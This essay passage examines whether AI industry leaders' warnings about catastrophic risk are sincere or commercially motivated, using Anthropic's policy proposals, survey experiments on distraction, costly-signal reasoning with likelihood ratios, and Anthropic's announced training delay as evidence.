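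The 2017 suggestion looks much like Amodei's 2026 plan, so it is hard to believe that he invented either the danger or the remedy to help sell shares in November 2026. Elon Musk and Sam Altman had also warned about AI before they founded OpenAI. But Altman's statements have changed so much since then that his 2015 blog post is weak evidence of what he believes now.

A belief can begin honestly and become convenient later. Having a stake in the answer can affect which evidence people notice and how hard they look for mistakes, even when they don't intend to deceive anybody. Amodei's early warnings are evidence for only some of his current claims. In 2013 he thought that AI might be very dangerous, but he could not yet have thought that the world would be safer with Anthropic at the front of the field, because Anthropic didn't exist. The company's founding, its investors and his own fortune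 all depend on that second belief, and nothing he said in 2013 or 2017 shows that he would hold it without that stake.

His change of mind about timing also has two explanations. Amodei says a slowdown became worthwhile because the models had become worth studying, which is a sensible reason. It also became commercially worthwhile for Anthropic. Karpf pointed out that the company was winning the race by September and was boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion. A slowdown that applies to every company hurts the leader less than its rivals. Both explanations could be true, and Amodei may not be able to tell how much each influenced him.

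### Whether warnings are bad for business

Alexander's remark that the plots would be "incredibly dumb" is somewhat convincing, because a company that tells officials its product might kill everyone is inviting them to interfere. In June 2026 the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for about three weeks, which a company trying to increase sales would not have wanted. Kayser-Bril mentions that the nuclear industry always minimised the risk of catastrophe. He thinks this shows how original the AI industry's strategy is, but it could also mean that frightening people is usually bad for business.

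Something that harms an industry can still help one company in it. Amodei says many recruits have joined Anthropic because it was known for some responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then take more interest in the practice, and that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. He calls this a "race to the top" and offers it as a defence of his strategy. It also means that a reputation for caution brings Anthropic talented staff and sometimes customers, and these benefits make up for the cost of some of its warnings and safety measures.

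None of this requires a plot, and Serazio never claimed there was one, so Alexander's reply largely misses his argument. But if a warning helps to sell AI whether or not the speaker intends it to, as Serazio's argument implies, then its sales value is no evidence about the speaker's intentions, let alone about whether AI is dangerous.

### Whether the proposed rules would shut out rivals

Listeners can check the charge of regulatory capture against the policies a company proposes. A company trying to protect itself would probably ask for a single federal law that overrides stricter state laws, protection from lawsuits for companies that comply, and duties that apply to small competitors as well as large ones.

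Amodei asked for nearly the opposite. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that a federal law should mainly set minimum requirements, that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that compliance should not protect companies from liability. Lawfare noted that in earlier writing he repeatedly asked legislators to spare smaller companies that weren't working at the frontier. The waiting period would apply to models with significantly greater capabilities, so it would often restrict the leading company first.

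Some parts of the plan favour companies that are already ahead. A shared limit on the rate of progress would make it harder for anyone to overtake them, and Amodei presented it as a way for developers to do safety work without sacrificing commercial advantage. Outside testing costs a rich company a smaller share of its revenue than it costs a poorer one. The export controls he wants to keep would hold back his Chinese competitors.

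From the published text, the charge looks mostly wrong about liability and state law and partly right about pacing. Much would depend on details Congress hasn't written, such as who licenses the testers and how a company just below the frontier could catch up. As Congress writes them, lobbyists could turn a fair proposal into one that protects the leading companies, whatever Amodei intended.

Sacks's alternative, relying on liability alone, deserves a similar check because it would suit investors in young AI companies. Testing costs money from the beginning, whereas a lawsuit comes only after harm.

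### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

The charge of distraction is the only one of the three that researchers have tested directly. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 participants, run between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that what the groups read would differ in topic but not in style.

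The headlines about extinction made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, which participants in every group considered more likely than catastrophe. In the first experiment, concern about AI's capacity for immediate harm rose slightly.

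In the second experiment, however, people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter less if they occurred, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. After a correction for the large number of comparisons, this difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. It did not appear in the third and largest experiment, so it was probably due to chance.

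These experiments make it unlikely that a few alarming headlines distract people from bias and deepfakes. They are much less informative about Kayser-Bril's claim, which concerned politicians. Survey participants can rate every danger as serious, but a parliament that spends a month on one law has less time for others. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to see AI as humanlike, likewise concludes that the experiments count against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention.

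Researchers could examine how the warnings of May 2023 affected work on present harms by comparing the committee time, enforcement money and research funding it received before and after. If the total for AI grew enough that present harms also received more, the warnings would have helped their critics.

### People who profit from reassurance

The leaders who play down the danger have financial interests at least as large as those of the leaders who warn about it. Investors in start-ups indirectly pay for any rule their companies have to follow. Those who back companies building on open models have reason to oppose liability for the original developers, as they did in the dispute over SB 1047. Marc Andreessen's firm is in this position, and its investments would benefit if others shared his belief that AI can't want to kill anyone.

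Huang has the most obvious financial interest, since a slowdown could reduce Nvidia's chip sales. Amodei also wants the United States to maintain its export controls, which limit what Nvidia can sell in China. Huang therefore stands to lose from two parts of the plan whose supporters he accused of hidden motives.

Alexander mentions in parentheses that Yann LeCun, the only one of deep learning's three "godfathers" who says he isn't worried, runs an AI company worth $3 billion. Alexander evidently wants the reader to discount LeCun's opinion, but LeCun was already sceptical as a scientist at Meta, long before he had this company. If Amodei's warnings from 2013 count in Amodei's favour, LeCun's earlier scepticism has to count in LeCun's, although Meta was hardly a neutral employer either. Many academics without a company share some of LeCun's doubts. Over half of the surveyed researchers put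 the chance of disaster at 10% or more, so up to half put it lower.

Financial interests are easiest to allow for when they all favour the same message. Huang's favour reassurance, so one would expect him to say something like "0% chance" whatever he privately believed. His advice in August that labs should pace themselves if they felt out of control is more informative, because he could lose sales if they followed it. Amodei's interests conflict, since a warning may attract staff and impress investors but may also bring regulators and frighten customers. A listener can't simply correct for his interests, because it isn't obvious which way they bias what he says.

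### How far a warning should move a listener

The likelihood ratio, introduced earlier for success in business, can also help a listener judge sincerity. Suppose the listener initially thinks there is a 20% chance that an executive believes his own warning about AI. Of 100 such executives, the listener would expect 20 to believe their warnings and 80 not to.

If warning about AI has little downside for executives and is good for business, most of them will do it. Suppose that 20 of 100 executives believe AI is dangerous, and that believers issue warnings with probability 0.8 and the others with probability 0.6. Then 16 believers and 48 others issue warnings, so a listener who hears a warning should raise the probability that the executive believes it by only five percentage points, from 20% to 25%.

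Now suppose that the executive does something expensive, such as giving up a profitable product. Fewer believers will do this, say 40%, but hardly anyone else will, say 5%. In a group of 20 believers and 80 others, eight believers and four others would do it, so 67% of those who did would be believers. Economists call such an act a costly signal. It is informative because someone who was pretending would lose more than they gained by it.

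| What the executive does | Probability if he believes the warning | Probability if he doesn't | Likelihood ratio | Chance that he believes it, from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issues a cheap warning | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.3 | 25% |
| Takes a costly step | 0.4 | 0.05 | 8 | 67% |
| Takes a step that looks costly but has business benefits | 0.4 | 0.2 | 2 | 33% |
| Takes no costly step | 0.6 | 0.95 | 0.6 | 14% |

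The numbers are invented. In this example, failing to take a costly step counts only slightly against an executive, because most sincere executives don't take it either. This matters for the complaint that Anthropic keeps building what it warns about. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press article, reports both the building and the warnings. Someone who feared AI but believed that less careful competitors would continue without him might well do the same.

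The listener's initial estimate of the speaker's sincerity also matters. For Amodei, 20% is surely too low, given what he said in 2013. A listener who starts at 80% moves only to 84% after a warning that requires little sacrifice from him, and so should spend less time on whether Amodei is sincere and more on whether he is right.

Estimating the danger itself takes a separate calculation. Suppose the listener thinks there is a 10% chance that the danger is as great as the executive says, and that an executive like him would have a 38% chance of believing in it if it were that great and an 18% chance if it weren't. Together these give the original 20% chance that he believes it. The warning that costs him nothing then raises the listener's estimate of the danger from 10% to about 10.6%, and the costly step raises it to about 15%. Even certainty that the executive was sincere would raise it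 only to 19%, because people can sincerely believe things that are false. The listener would need the executive's evidence to justify a higher estimate.

The same method works for reassurance. Suppose a chip seller has a 90% chance of saying there is no danger if he believes it, and a 70% chance if he privately has doubts. A listener who was 50% sure that the seller believed it should be 56% sure after hearing him say it. Reassurance that put the speaker's own money at risk would be more persuasive. For example, an investor who was sure that AI couldn't cause a catastrophe could offer to insure other people against one, up to the amount he could pay.

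### Anthropic's training delay

On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had delayed the first and largest stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and the model's alignment. This looks like a costly signal. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay and that it would grow if progress by January was unsatisfactory. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, adds that the company had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, some of them senior, from the teams that build its models. Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones.

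Outside forecasters thought the delay would do little for safety. Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that it postponed dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days in the AI Futures Project's model, though he suspects the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is small because the rest of the company's research continues. A 14-day wait would do more if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period of rapid progress. It would then delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, calculated that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days. They used the same project's model, so the two results are not independent.

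Lifland wants AI companies to pause their research as soon as possible, which gives him a reason to find Anthropic's measures too small. The mathematician Olle Häggström is harsher. He had compared the AI race to driving through fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he concluded that Amodei was offering to slow down to 85.

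These estimates measure how much the delay helps everyone else, but its value as a signal depends on how much Anthropic gives up. A company that publicly burned a billion dollars would give a strong sign of commitment even if it made no one safer. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. If a rival released a better model during the delay, Anthropic could lose customers for much longer than six weeks.

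The cost of the pause to Anthropic is difficult to see from outside. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) wondered whether the company had finished one round of training and was using its computers for the next stage, as it would have done anyway, in which case the pause would have cost almost nothing. Another commenter replied that the staff transfers were themselves costly, and a third expected an employee to expose the company if the pause were fake. The evaluators who now work inside Anthropic could settle this by comparing the delay with the company's earlier training schedule.

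Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, to $106.45, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), so investors didn't behave as though the company had hurt itself. If companies can expect such a reward, insincere ones will announce delays too, and a delay becomes much weaker evidence of sincerity. But Anthropic could not have been sure of the reaction, and the announcement may not have caused it. Nolan describes rumours that weekend that the company had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption, which could have excited investors more than the delay did. The shares had also fallen below their $83 offer price the week before, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, so they might have partly recovered anyway.

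Anthropic took less risk by announcing the delay 11 days after completing its share sale, which raised $81 billion, more than any company before it. Announcing the delay just before the sale would have been a braver test of what investors thought.

All this suggests a likelihood ratio closer to two than to eight. A ratio of two would raise a sceptic's confidence that Amodei is sincere from 20% to 33%, and a believer's from 80% to 89%. By Sacks's standard the delay counts in Anthropic's favour, since the company slowed down a little without waiting for anything in return. Anthropic could send a much stronger signal by adopting the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to impose, or by letting outside evaluators decide when training may resume.

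### Testimony and argument

Financial interest affects the weight of testimony because the listener has to rely on the speaker. When Amodei says that an unpublished test frightened him, the listener has only his honesty and judgment to rely on, so anything that might distort either is relevant. But whether an argument's premises are true and its conclusion follows doesn't depend on who makes it. A tobacco company could be right that a study was too small, and the way to find out would be to look at the study.

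Most statements by technology leaders mix evidence that others can check with personal judgment, and it helps to separate them. Amodei's September warning, for example, rested partly on the Hugging Face attack and on AI's faster progress. METR has investigated both, so listeners needn't rely on his word alone, though the public can't see much of METR's evidence about the pace of progress. His forecast of what a stronger swarm could do is mostly his own judgment, so his interests should make listeners more careful about that part. Huang compared AI with cars, which became safer as they advanced, and the strength of that argument depends on how much AI resembles cars.

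Financial interest does give people one legitimate reason to treat an argument differently. Someone with a stake tends to present the facts that help him, so even a sound argument may leave out something important. People can correct for this by looking for what is missing, preferably with help from someone who has the opposite interest or none. Readers of Amodei's November essay might start with the passage on his company's strategy, where his judgment matches his financial interest more closely than on any other question. He concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field" but says he thinks Anthropic's record justifies the strategy overall. He does not compare that record with what would have happened without Anthropic.

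Karpf accepts Amodei's statement that commercial incentives can make the dangers of AI worse, and applies it to Amodei as well. He concludes that readers should take Amodei's essays just seriously enough to stop trusting him with so much power.
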